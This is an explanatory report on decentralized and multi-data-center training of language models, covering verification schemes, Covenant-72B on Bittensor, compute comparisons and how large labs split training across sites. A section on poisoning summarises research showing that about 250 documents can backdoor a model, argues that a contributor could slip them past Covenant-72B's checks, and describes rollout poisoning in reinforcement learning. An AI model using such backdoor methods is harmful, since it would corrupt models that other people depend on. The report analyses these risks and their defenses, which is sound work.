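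The validator runs checks that need less computation on more contributors. It confirms that an update arrived on time and in the right format, and compares a few of the contributor's parameters with its own. Each failure multiplies the running average by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce it to less than a quarter of its earlier value.

Gauntlet subtracts the lowest score in the network from each contributor's score and pays in proportion to the square of the result. This should discourage people from splitting their hardware among several names. If scores rose in proportion to computing power, one entry with a score of 4 would earn 16 shares, while two entries of half the size would earn 4 each, or 8 together. Squaring doesn't help against duplicates that take no extra computing power, since two identical entries with a score of 4 would earn 32 together. Only the test with assigned text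 guards against such duplicates.

These methods all rely on incentives and statistics. Lidin and colleagues do not prove that honest work is the most profitable strategy, but their 1.2-billion-parameter model did about as well on three benchmarks as a conventionally trained one.

### Repeating the work

A network can get a firmer guarantee by having several machines do the same job. The startup Gensyn developed a protocol for this, which Arun, St Arnaud and colleagues (2025) describe in *Verde*:

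1. Two or more providers run the same training program on the same data, and each publishes a short digital fingerprint of its result.
2. If the fingerprints match, the client accepts the result.
3. If they differ, a referee has the providers compare records until it finds the first training step on which they disagree. By halving the run each time, it could find that step among 1,000 in ten comparisons.
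4. Within that step, the referee finds the first disputed operation, such as one matrix multiplication, recomputes it and rejects the provider that got it wrong.

The referee does very little computing, and the client is guaranteed the correct result as long as at least one provider is honest. This guarantee is mathematical, apart from the usual assumption that nobody can forge a fingerprint. It also rules out poisoned updates, provided the prescribed program and data are clean.

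Verde requires every job to run at least twice. Gensyn also had to write software that performs operations in the same order on all hardware so that honest results match across different chips, which sacrifices some speed. Exact checking also rules out useful deviations. Lidin and colleagues wanted contributors to be free to improve on the standard recipe, for instance by processing more text in the time allowed, but a protocol like Verde would reject the result.

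### Deposits

A network can save most of the cost of repeating work by repeating only a random sample and requiring a deposit that contributors lose if caught cheating. Suppose a contributor spends $50 an hour on hardware and earns $60, and the network repeats 5 percent of the hours. Someone who does no work would still collect an average of $57 an hour, so the network would need a deposit of more than $940 to make honest work pay better. If it checked only 1 percent of the hours, it would need more than $4,940.

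This calculation assumes that every check catches a cheat and that contributors care about profit. A saboteur with a few thousand dollars to spend could ignore it. Large deposits also keep out honest people with little money. The Gauntlet paper mentions deposits only for validators. Contributors who misbehave lose their score and therefore their future income.

### Limiting the damage from one update

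None of these methods catches everything immediately, so networks also limit how much a single update can change the result. Suppose 19 of 20 contributors want to change a parameter by 0.01 and the last one sends −10. The average is about −0.49, so one contributor has decided the result. If the network uses the median instead, the result is still 0.01. As long as more than half of the values are honest, the median provably lies between the lowest and highest honest values.

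The guarantee from robust averaging is weaker than it looks because an attacker can stay inside the honest range and push in the same direction every time. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that an attacker controlling 20 percent of the machines could cut an image classifier's accuracy by 50 percent despite robust averaging, and could also plant backdoors without hurting accuracy. The models tested were tiny by current standards.

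Medians also work poorly with sparse updates. Covenant-72B's contributors each sent 64 of every 4,096 entries, so most would have sent nothing for most parameters, and the median would nearly always have been zero. Covenant AI chose a simpler method that scales every update relative to the median length of all updates, so an attacker can't gain influence by sending enormous numbers. With 20 contributors, each has a weight of about 5 percent. Lidin and colleagues say that more sophisticated methods either add a lot of overhead or slow down training.

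### How Covenant-72B admitted and paid contributors

Covenant AI started training Covenant-72B in September 2025 on Bittensor, a blockchain network with its own currency, TAO. A blockchain is a public record that many computers keep jointly. Bittensor is divided into subnets, each with its own task. On each subnet, the owner sets the rules, "miners" do the work, and validators score it. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) reports that, at the time of the study, miners received 41 percent of new TAO, validators 41 percent, and the subnet's owner 18 percent.

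According to Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, anyone could join by creating an online storage folder and posting its location and a key for reading it on the blockchain. But participants needed eight B200 GPUs, which excluded almost everyone.

At the end of each round, contributors uploaded their compressed updates, the validator selected at most 20 of them, and everyone downloaded those and applied the average. Lidin and colleagues set the rewards so that there were usually a few more contributors than places and someone could step in when another left. On average, 24.4 contributors submitted updates per round and 16.9 had theirs selected, so about 31 percent of submissions went unused. They report that some failed checks, were of low quality or looked like copies, but they give no breakdown, so the figures don't show how many people tried to cheat.

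At least 70 registered identities contributed over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants because identities can change hands. But one owner can also hold several identities, so there could have been fewer than 70 participants.

Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, a guide for participants, describes misbehavior from the time of the 1.2-billion-parameter run. Some miners copied updates from other people's storage. Others did good work until they had a high rating, then switched off their machines and kept benefiting from the rating. The second tactic is easier when validators test few miners at a time. A subnet can have at most 192 miners, according to CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO*, a German-language explainer. If a subnet were full and a validator tested five miners per round, it would test each miner about once every 38 rounds, or every 54 minutes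 at the 84 seconds per round that Learn Bittensor reports. The checks that take less compute would catch a miner who sent nothing, but probably not one who sent a weak update.

In the most serious incident, a saboteur disrupted the whole subnet on Christmas Day, presumably in 2024, by sending updates containing very large numbers. The developers took 48 hours to fix the problem. The Gauntlet paper, published the following May, describes a defense against this kind of attack, which is to rescale all updates to the same length before combining them. The paper acknowledges that a contributor could still do harm that the score doesn't detect, or submit one bad update before the score falls.

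Paying for results also attracts people who are good at finding loopholes. Covenant AI ran a separate competition called Crusades, and TAO Daily's *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap* reports that miners "broke it" within a day, so the company had to launch a new version immediately.

### How few poisoned contributions are enough

Learn Bittensor puts AI training's tolerance for mistakes at about 5 to 7.5 percent, compared with 49 percent dishonest participants for Bitcoin, but cites no experiment. The network merged 15 updates per round at the time, so the claimed tolerance is about one bad update per round (6.7 percent).

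Planting a backdoor may take very little poisoned data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included poisoned documents. About 250 of these documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training tokens. With 100 documents, the attack didn't work reliably.

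These 250 documents contained roughly 420,000 tokens, less than 4 percent of the about 11.8 million tokens each contributor trained on per round in Covenant-72B's standard setup. A contributor could have trained on them along with the assigned text and still passed the copying test. The loss score would hardly have changed, because validators measure it on ordinary web text, which doesn't contain the trigger phrase.

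The comparison is limited because the backdoor made the models produce gibberish, which is easier to teach than a subtle behavior. Souly and colleagues also trained their models conventionally, so every document affected the model directly. In a decentralized run, compression and averaging with 19 other updates may or may not dilute the poison.

Reinforcement learning has a different weakness. *Hail to the Thief*, a paper from the startup Gensyn, examines systems in which participants exchange rollouts as text and learn from one another's. The attacker never touches the weights and only has to write a rollout that earns a high reward and contains the unwanted content. If the scoring program checks only the final answer to a math problem, a correct solution with a malicious sentence in the middle gets full marks, and training makes both more likely. The paper reports attack success rates of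 up to 100 percent after as few as 50 iterations. It also presents two defenses, one for participants who all train the same model and one for participants with different models, which stopped up to 100 percent of attacks. A network that checks how probable each rollout is under the assigned model, as INTELLECT-2's did, should catch inserted text more easily.

### IOTA's failed launch

Open networks are harder to protect when they use pipeline parallelism. One node that sends false activations spoils the batch for all later stages, and the loss at the end doesn't show which node was responsible. To find out, a validator would have to recompute individual stages.

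Macrocosmos launched an open network in June 2025 with IOTA, the system it later used for Orion-100B. Anyone could join, and the goal was to train a 15-billion-parameter model in five stages. Cruz writes that the system "fell over almost immediately" because of overload and adversarial attacks, which he does not describe.

In July the company cut the model to 1.5 billion parameters and three layers, small enough for quick experiments. It ran more than 700 of them between August 2025 and April 2026, training on almost 15 trillion tokens in total. It also rebuilt its whole codebase and increased the speed about tenfold. It moved to larger models only after that, ending with Orion-100B.

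The changes Cruz describes are mostly about speed and coping with nodes that fail. Orion-100B does not show whether the system can now withstand attacks, because Macrocosmos rented the GPUs for that run, and Cruz lists untrusted contributors among the future steps. A second IOTA network, Train at Home, is already open to the public, but he says it needs more work before its speed and learning are acceptable.

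Pluralis has had a similar gap. Node0, its 2025 public run, used what Snewin calls "a weak form of verification", which checked that participants were running the official code. He writes that the system should eventually check the work of each stage and tolerate dishonest nodes during averaging.

### Who checks the validators?

Gauntlet's checks are only as trustworthy as the validators who run them. To limit the influence of unreliable validators, Bittensor uses an algorithm called Yuma Consensus, which weights each validator's scores by its stake, the amount of TAO it has committed, and cuts scores above the stake-weighted median down to the median. If validators with 40, 35 and 25 percent of the stake give a miner scores of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.90, the median is 0.10, so the algorithm reduces the 0.90 to 0.10. This protection fails if one validator, or a group acting together, holds more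 than half of the stake, because its score is then always the median.

That condition was often close to failing. Lui and Sun examined blockchain records for all 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In a typical subnet, the richest 1 percent of wallets held about 90 percent of the stake, and in more than half of the subnets, less than 1 percent of wallets held a majority. Miners' earnings correlated more closely with their stake (0.5 to 0.8) than with the trust scores that validators gave them (0.1 to 0.3). Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another company in decentralized AI. Their data end before Covenant-72B and a major change to Bittensor's rules in February 2025, so the distribution may have changed.

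Covenant AI's own system depended even more directly on a single validator, the one with the largest stake, which kept the official copy of the model and published the list of updates to merge. This validator sometimes ran out of memory during the 72-billion-parameter run, and Covenant AI reports that this could knock contributors out of sync. All updates also passed through storage run by the cloud company Cloudflare.

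Control of Bittensor became a public dispute soon after Lidin and colleagues published their Covenant-72B report in March 2026. On April 9, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving the network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI accused Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor, of punitive actions and said that he kept authority over a supposedly decentralized network. The price of TAO fell 15 percent. Steeves and Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, had co-authored the Gauntlet paper a year earlier.

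BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* summarizes Covenant AI's accusations that Bittensor suspended TAO payments to the company's subnets, withdrew its moderation rights and devalued its infrastructure, and that visible token sales put it under economic pressure during the dispute. BTC-ECHO noted that nobody had independently confirmed these claims. If payments did stop, this matters beyond Covenant AI, because Gauntlet gives contributors a reason to behave well only while there is money to pay them. People close to Steeves announced a new model that would tie ownership of a subnet to locked tokens.

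Covenant AI had run three subnets, for pre-training, reinforcement learning and renting out computing power. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a late-April post on the company's blog, reports that Dare sold tokens within hours of the announcement. It also says the pre-training subnet now plans to train a model with a trillion parameters, about 14 times as many as Covenant-72B.

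## How large are the decentralized runs completed so far?

Covenant-72B appears to be the largest decentralized pre-training run by compute completed as of early October 2026, although two organizers have claimed larger models. Covenant AI announced it on March 10, 2026, according to BlockEden.xyz. Its 72 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens give about 4.8e23 FLOP (6 × parameters × tokens). The trillion-parameter model now planned on Bittensor would be much larger.

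### From volunteers to Covenant-72B

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), a Pluralis paper, cites an early run in which volunteers with consumer hardware took 22 days to finish a job that would have taken eight V100s more than three months. Eight V100s running at full rated speed would perform about 8e21 FLOP in three months, a sixtieth of Covenant-72B's total, and chips never sustain their rated speed in training.

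Research teams then tried similar conditions on machines they controlled. For example, Ryabinin and colleagues used 400 T4 GPUs, and Jaghouar and colleagues rented sites in Canada, Finland and the United States. Prime Intellect describes INTELLECT-1, from late 2024, as the first globally trained language model with 10 billion parameters. The table lists the main public pre-training runs since then.

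| Run | Organizer | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 100 | 6e22 |
| Consilience 40B | Nous Research | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 30 | 2.9e23 |
| Node0-7.5B | Pluralis | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 5 | 1.6e21 |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | September 2025 to March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 15 | 4.8e23 |
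| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis | May to June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 532 billion | 62 | 2.7e22 |
| Orion-100B | Macrocosmos | Reported June 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 0.01 | 7e20 |
| Pluralis-13B | Pluralis | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 5 | 4.9e21 |
| Crowd-v1 | CrowdGPT | Released 2026 | 0.5 to 0.7 billion | None as of August 2026 | 0 | 0 |

A few of these figures differ between sources. Pluralis lists 531.8 billion tokens for Pluralis-8B, while Avraham and colleagues give 500 billion. Avraham and colleagues also report a measured total of 3.08e22 FLOP, 12 to 19 percent above the formula's estimate. Lidin and colleagues describe Consilience as ongoing, so its entry covers only a checkpoint. Epoch AI put the largest runs of December 2025 at 6e22 to 6e23 FLOP. The upper end is presumably Consilience and is about twice the formula's estimate.

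The runs in the table used about 8.6e23 FLOP in total. By the same formula, Meta used 8.4e23 FLOP to pre-train Llama 2 70B, which it released in 2023.

### Large models with little training

Orion-100B has the most parameters of any model in the table, and Cruz calls it, to his company's knowledge, the largest distributed pre-training run over the open internet. But it used less compute than any other model that saw data at all:

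- Orion-100B: 6 × 100 billion parameters × 1.1 billion tokens ≈ 6.6e20 FLOP
- Covenant-72B: 6 × 72 billion parameters × 1.1 trillion tokens ≈ 4.8e23 FLOP

Covenant-72B therefore took about 700 times as much compute. Orion-100B is good evidence that a pipeline of 16 machines can handle a model of that size, but it was trained on only one token for every 90 parameters. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Charles and colleagues used, would have required 2 trillion tokens. The network processed about 9,000 tokens a second during training, so this would have taken seven years, not counting synchronization.

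Macrocosmos had spent only about $2,900 when it stopped the run, based on two days on 48 A100s at the $1.25 per chip-hour that Cruz quotes.

The blockchain company 0G also claims to have trained a larger model than Covenant-72B. In a press release, 0G Labs (2026) says that it trained DiLoCoX-107B, with 107 billion parameters, in July 2025 over 1 Gbps connections, using technology it developed with China Mobile. The release gives no token count. To match Covenant-72B's compute, 0G would have had to train the model on about 740 billion tokens. In the same release, 0G announced a public retraining of the model and said it would release all the weights when that finished. It does not appear to have reported finishing. On its website, 0G describes DiLoCoX as a general training framework and acknowledges that Covenant-72B is a working model that people can download.

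CrowdGPT, a project that wants volunteers to train a shared model, has released a model that was still untrained as of August 2026. According to the model's description page, *Crowd-v1*, the weights are random and the model can't produce coherent text. The page gives the size as 657.8 million parameters in one place and about 502 million in another, and the weight files match the smaller number.

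The same caution applies to the Bittensor plan. Training a trillion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter would take 1.2e26 FLOP if every parameter were active for every token, about 250 times as much as Covenant-72B. A mixture-of-experts model would need less, and a short demonstration like Orion-100B would need only a tiny fraction of that.

### Who supplied the machines

| Run | Hardware |
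|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 14 nodes with 112 H100s, from approved contributors |
| Consilience 40B | Approved contributors on Nous Research's Psyche network |
| Node0-7.5B | A volunteer network |
| Covenant-72B | About 17 contributors at a time, each with at least eight B200s |
| Pluralis-8B | About 60 contributor nodes at a time, plus 44 nodes run by Pluralis |
| Orion-100B | 48 A100s in five US data centers, all rented by Macrocosmos |
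| Pluralis-13B | Home, cloud and marketplace GPUs |

Only some of these runs had many independent owners, and Orion-100B was not one of them.

INTELLECT-1 depended on donated computing power. In the *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024), Prime Intellect thanks 26 companies and individuals for it, including Hugging Face, Arcee AI and the research firm SemiAnalysis. Many of the others are listed only by username. At most 14 nodes ran at once, so some contributors must have taken turns or shared a node.

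Pluralis-8B came closest to a volunteer network of ordinary machines. Avraham and colleagues counted 612 clients, by IP address, that tried to join. The run admitted only about 60 contributors at a time, so just 208 clients got in, typically after waiting almost six hours. More machines would not necessarily have helped. Pluralis chose not to add its own nodes to the slowest stage because it expected the extra replicas to drift apart and slow learning by more than the added speed would make up for.

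The network was small, with a combined rated speed of about 39,700 trillion operations a second in the middle of the run, equal to 40 H100s. A cluster of that size running at the centralized baseline's efficiency would have processed the 500 billion tokens in about three weeks, while the public run took 40 days.

Pluralis probably supplied more than half of that computing power. Its 24 nodes in the first and last stages were rated at an average of 504 trillion operations a second. If its 20 nodes in the middle stages were equally fast, its share was about 56 percent. The share was much higher at the start, when the first outsiders were joining, and Pluralis's public dashboard showed it at 92 percent on May 19.

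Many of the outside machines were not home computers either. The median node had 504 gigabytes of RAM, many times what a gaming PC has. By late June, 35 percent of the contributed nodes used the L40S, a data-center card, while the share using the RTX 4090, a gaming card, had fallen from 32 to 9 percent. Pluralis says its runs combine GPUs in people's homes with machines from large cloud providers and small operators on rental marketplaces.

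### How much of the time the chips were training

| Run | Training phase | Synchronization | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 38 minutes | 7 to 8.3 minutes | 82 to 84% |
| Covenant-72B | 20 minutes | 70 seconds | 94.5% |
| Orion-100B | 100 minutes | 22 minutes | 82% |

All these times originally come from the developers of the runs. For INTELLECT-1, Epoch AI gives a synchronization time of 7 minutes, and Lidin and colleagues give 8.3 minutes when the run had about 14 nodes. Covenant-72B had seven times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1 but synchronized in about a seventh of the time, mainly because it compressed its updates far more.

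Orion-100B's share of time spent training is not comparable with the other two, because its nodes also exchanged activations during the training phase. This held them to about 65 percent of data-center speed, or 30.8 percent of the chips' rated speed. They reached 82 percent of data-center speed in the best six hours, when no nodes joined or left. Cruz expects that 100 inner steps instead of 10 would raise the share to 97.8 percent without harming the model, but the run did not test this.

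The share for Covenant-72B describes a single round, and the whole run took much longer than the round times imply. An average round covered about 200 million tokens, so the full 1.1 trillion tokens required roughly 5,500 rounds. At 21 minutes each, these would have taken about 80 days, but the announcement came six months after the run started. Outages, slower periods and later fine-tuning may account for the difference. Lidin and colleagues report that participation was lower than planned, so the team had to hold the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps midway through to extend the schedule.

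Based on the same numbers, Covenant-72B's average round ran at about 7e16 FLOP a second. This is about one-thirteenth of the 9e17 FLOP a second that Epoch AI estimated as the effective speed of Covenant AI's network in December 2025, which makes the estimate doubtful. Epoch AI may have counted the chips' rated speed or included hardware that was not contributing to the model.

### Quality against centralized models

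Lidin and colleagues tested several decentralized and centralized models under the same conditions. The results below are percentages of correct answers. K2 is a 65-billion-parameter model that the research group LLM360 trained in an ordinary cluster.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Llama 2 7B (centralized) | Consilience 40B | Covenant-72B | K2 (centralized) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (FLOP) | 6e22 | 8.4e22 | 2.9e23 | 4.8e23 | 5.5e23 |
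| ARC-Challenge | 44.8 | 45.1 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.8 | 73.8 | 55.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 |
| PIQA | 77.4 | 78.7 | 76.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 43.8 | 44.2 | 35.2 | 44.0 | 48.0 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 76.2 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 |
| WinoGrande | 63.3 | 69.4 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 |
| MMLU | 32.7 | 41.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 |

Covenant-72B did better than K2 on three tests and worse on four, with about 13 percent less compute. That is the best evidence so far that a large decentralized run can come close to a centralized one. Covenant AI, which competes with the organizers of the other decentralized runs, reported the results itself, but it published the model's weights and the test settings so others can repeat the measurements. The two models also differed in their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Covenant AI finished pre-training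 with about 14 billion tokens of higher-quality text, including instructions and math, which may have raised some scores. The chat version of Covenant-72B followed instructions better than K2's chat version but did worse on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, scoring 63.9 percent against 79.0 percent.

*ImportAI 449*, an issue of an AI research newsletter, describes Covenant-72B as somewhat old-fashioned for 2026, comparing it to a standard model from 2023 or 2024.

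INTELLECT-1 trailed Llama 2 7B on all seven tests, by two points or less on four and by six to nine points on the other three. Llama 2 7B is the older model, but it was trained with 40 percent more compute, which explains some of the gap. Epoch AI judged INTELLECT-1 more favorably, using scores that Prime Intellect had reported. It found the model about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small centrally trained model from around the same time that took a similar amount of compute.

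Consilience did worst, scoring below INTELLECT-1 on every test despite using almost five times as much compute. Its 24.2 percent on MMLU, where each question has four possible answers, is no better than guessing. Part of the reason may be that its training data included computer code and text in many languages, while the tests are in English. The compression method, DeMo, may also have reduced its quality. Nobody has trained the same model on the same data in a single cluster, so there is no way to separate these possible causes.

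Avraham and colleagues compared Pluralis-8B with a centralized reference run, but that run ended after 27,000 steps, less than half of the 60,000 in the public run. Up to that point, the centralized run's loss was slightly lower. Pluralis had set the learning rate to decline over 154,900 steps, enough for one pass through its 1.3-trillion-token dataset. It stopped the public run after 39 percent of those steps, when the learning rate was still at about 60 percent of its peak, so the final loss of 2.41 is that of an unfinished model. Pluralis describes its latest run, Pluralis-13B, as a systems test.

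## How do leading AI companies train across several data centers?

Unlike the organizers of decentralized runs, companies that train the leading models can afford hundreds of thousands of chips, but they may not find one place with enough electricity to run them. Epoch AI expects training clusters to reach 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the largest US power plant can produce. The head of NextEra, the country's largest utility, has said that some sites could readily support one gigawatt but five would "take some work".

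Paying more does little to speed up a connection to the grid. Utilities take more than 55 months to process a request for 200 megawatts or more. They also hesitate to build lines for a single huge customer, because demand for AI might fall or the customer might go bankrupt. Even the highest-capacity transmission lines in the US carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances, while China, India and the EU have some that carry over 10. Companies can burn gas on site instead, but as of 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center that would generate more than a gigawatt that way.

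Using several medium-sized sites avoids many of these problems, since each can be built near a power plant with spare capacity. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the existing US grid could supply another 76 gigawatts to data centers if they cut their consumption during the 22 busiest hours of the year.

### What the companies have disclosed

Google has published the clearest evidence of multi-site training. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on its first Gemini models, says that Google trained the largest, Gemini Ultra, on its own TPU chips in several data centers. The chips were grouped into superpods, each with 4,096 chips according to *Multicluster training*, a set of reference notes on the technique. Each superpod split one copy of the model across its chips, and Google used data parallelism across superpods. Google's network was fast enough for the superpods to synchronize at every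 step, as in ordinary training. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same arrangement with pods of 8,960 newer chips.

Neither report gives the distance between the data centers. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 2.5 needed 2 to 20 pods and suspects that they were in two to four neighboring buildings, perhaps on Google's campus in New Albany, Ohio. SemiAnalysis describes a more spread-out group of Google sites around Omaha, three of them about 15 miles apart and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln, Nebraska. It expected these sites to form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. "Multiple data centers" may therefore mean buildings on one campus or sites in different cities.

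OpenAI has disclosed even less about GPT-4.5. *Introducing GPT-4.5* mentions "Microsoft Azure AI supercomputers", in the plural, and *Multicluster training* records that OpenAI confirmed using several clusters. The same notes quote an OpenAI paper on power, which mentions jobs that fill "multiple datacenters in the same grid". This doesn't show how far apart the data centers are, since one grid covers most of the eastern half of the US.

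Microsoft's two Fairwater data centers, built for training AI models, are in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says land and power constraints made it necessary to spread the work across sites. Its *Infinite scale* (2025) adds that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any single facility. The company joined the sites with a dedicated network and added 120,000 miles of fiber in a year. The industry usually counts every strand in a cable separately, so the total cable length is probably far shorter. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, has put the network's capacity at up to 400 terabits per second (Tbps).

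Neither announcement names a model trained across the two states. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud, said that companies would need to train across regions but that "nobody's really run into that problem yet".

Amazon's Project Rainier, a cluster of roughly a gigawatt that serves the AI company Anthropic, is a similar case. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) cites an unnamed person who said the cluster spans Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. Most of its chips handle users' requests. Anthropic trains on some of them in the evening and pauses during the day, when demand rises. Each training job could stay within one state, so the article does not show that any run spans all three.

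Equipment makers now sell "scale-across" networks for training across data centers. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google introduced its Virgo network in 2026 to run a whole campus as one system, and that Cisco and Marvell are developing hardware for longer links. In July, the networking company DriveNets (2026) announced what it calls the first commercial long-distance cluster. It connects two groups of Nvidia H200 chips 52 miles apart at 111.2 Tbps. The chips belong to WhiteFiber, an infrastructure provider, so developers without their own sites may soon be able to rent such a cluster.

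### Nvidia's test over 1,000 kilometers

In a published test, Nvidia trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, first on 3,072 GPUs in a Chicago data center and then on the same number split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers away. A signal took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip between the sites. The split run reached over 96 percent of the single-site speed, with the chips working at 49 percent of their rated speed instead of 51 percent.

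The engineers used data parallelism between the sites and reduced the traffic by exchanging gradients in three stages. Suppose each site has four replicas and the gradient consists of only four numbers:

1. The replicas at each site divide the gradient among themselves. The first replica adds up the site's four values for the first number, the second does so for the second number, and so on.
2. Each replica swaps its total with its counterpart at the other site, and both add the two totals together.
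3. The replicas at each site share the results, so that each has the full gradient.

Only four numbers cross the long link in each direction, instead of the sixteen that would cross if every replica sent its own gradient to the other site. The system also sends the gradients in pieces while the chips are still computing, which keeps much of the delay from slowing training.

Unlike DiLoCo, this method synchronizes at every step, so the replicas never drift apart. Apart from rounding, the model should come out the same as it would at a single site, and only speed can suffer. However, the test was small compared with a single Fairwater site, which can hold hundreds of thousands of GPUs. If chips are added without a proportional increase in batch size, each step gets shorter and the same 21 milliseconds take up a larger share of it. Nvidia also doesn't give the bandwidth of the link.

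### Epoch AI's design for 10 gigawatts

Epoch AI studied whether data parallelism between distant sites would still be practical at 10 gigawatts. It identified 23 gas power plants in the eastern US that run well below capacity, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. In its design, a company builds a data center near each plant and connects the sites in a ring with 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The sites would hold 3.7 million GPUs and could perform 5e28 FLOP in about 100 days, roughly 100,000 times the training compute of Covenant-72B.

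The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token. Epoch AI assumes that every site synchronizes at every step:

- 2,000 trillion training tokens ÷ 1.1 billion tokens per batch ≈ 1.8 million steps
- 100 days ÷ 1.8 million steps ≈ 4.8 seconds per step
- 72 trillion parameters × 16 bits ≈ 1.15 million gigabits per synchronization
- 1.15 million gigabits ÷ 6 million gigabits per second ≈ 0.19 seconds
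- 4,800 kilometers × 5 microseconds per kilometer = 0.024 seconds of signal delay

Synchronization therefore takes about 0.22 seconds, less than 5 percent of the time spent computing. Even if the two never overlapped, synchronization would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days.

The result depends heavily on the batch size. Epoch AI extrapolated a batch size of 1.1 billion tokens from published research, while DeepSeek v3 used at most 63 million. If batches larger than DeepSeek's brought no benefit, each step would last only about 0.27 seconds, and 0.22 seconds of synchronization would make the run up to 80 percent longer. The company could avoid most of this slowdown by overlapping communication with computation or by buying more bandwidth, since signal delay is only about a tenth of the synchronization time.

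More bandwidth would be affordable, because the network costs very little compared with everything else:

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Laying the fiber, including material | $290 million |
| Network switches at the 23 sites | $120 million |
| Building the data centers | $90 billion |
| Racks of GPUs | $150 billion |

The network accounts for less than 0.2 percent of the total cost, though real networks may cost far more. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, saying that Microsoft alone had signed over $10 billion in deals with fiber companies. Microsoft's network serves more purposes than this one would, but even $10 billion would add only about 4 percent to the cost of the design.

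Epoch AI acknowledges that these plants probably couldn't provide that much capacity, but presents them as evidence that companies could find that much power nearby. It chose pre-training as the hardest case, because reinforcement learning is easier to divide. It sees little benefit in splitting a run among a thousand or more very small data centers, "except perhaps for concealing them".

### Why the large sites come first

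Although training across distant sites looks feasible, Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Every long link between sites can fail, and the software for scheduling work and saving progress becomes more complicated. A company would also need permits from many local authorities, plus more for fiber that crosses state lines. A single campus is also the safer investment, because it can run any training method that distant sites can, as well as any future method that needs much more communication. For clusters above 10 gigawatts, Epoch AI expects companies to connect several sites, each drawing between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts.

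Meta's newest cluster fits this forecast. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several connected buildings in New Albany, Ohio, where Meta trained its Muse models. Meta plans to expand the cluster to about a million GPUs working in lockstep.

Keeping so many chips synchronized is hard even on one campus. Lee and colleagues report one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours during training, later improved to one per 54,000. A job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 28 minutes at the first rate, and a job on a million GPUs would stop about every three minutes even at the improved rate. These frequent stops are one reason for interest in Decoupled DiLoCo. Google DeepMind (2026) points out that the method also helps a company whose sites receive new chips at different times.

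### Sites in different countries

None of these companies describes a training run that crossed a national border, although Guthrie has said Microsoft's network can combine data centers around the world. The public examples of such runs come from smaller developers, such as Prime Intellect, which tested DiLoCo across Canada, Finland and the US.

In November 2026, Core Automation reported training a model with about 32 billion parameters across two sites some 9,000 miles (14,500 kilometers) apart. At that distance, the sites were almost certainly in different countries. The company is looking for new learning algorithms to replace large-scale pre-training and reinforcement learning, according to Sacra's *Continual Learning to Replace Pretraining*.

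The link between the sites carried 25 gigabits per second (Gbps). Sending one 16-bit number for each of the model's 32 billion parameters over it takes about 20 seconds, while a signal takes about 0.07 seconds to cover the distance. If each step took 5 seconds and the sites exchanged full gradients after every step, the chips would spend 80 percent of their time waiting. With 100 steps between exchanges, they would wait about 4 percent of the time. A link like this is therefore too slow for ordinary data parallelism with a model of this size, but fast enough for low-communication training.

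For the largest models, the capacity of undersea cables would be a bigger obstacle than distance. MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic, can carry 200 Tbps in total, a thirtieth of what each link in Epoch AI's design needs. Sending one update of the 72-trillion-parameter model would occupy the entire cable for almost six seconds, longer than the training step. Synchronizing every 100 steps would add only about 1 percent to the training time, but the longer interval might reduce the model's quality.

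Training in several countries would also put the weights in several countries. With data parallelism, each government would have a full copy of the model within its reach. Pipeline parallelism would prevent that, but the sites would have to communicate far more often.

Training across several countries might give a company access to power it couldn't get at home. Sites in distant time zones would also let it train wherever it was night and users needed fewer chips. Anthropic reportedly trains on Project Rainier in the evening, when user demand is lower. But a company training across countries would have to deal with permits and legal duties in each one.

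### Dedicated fiber and the open internet

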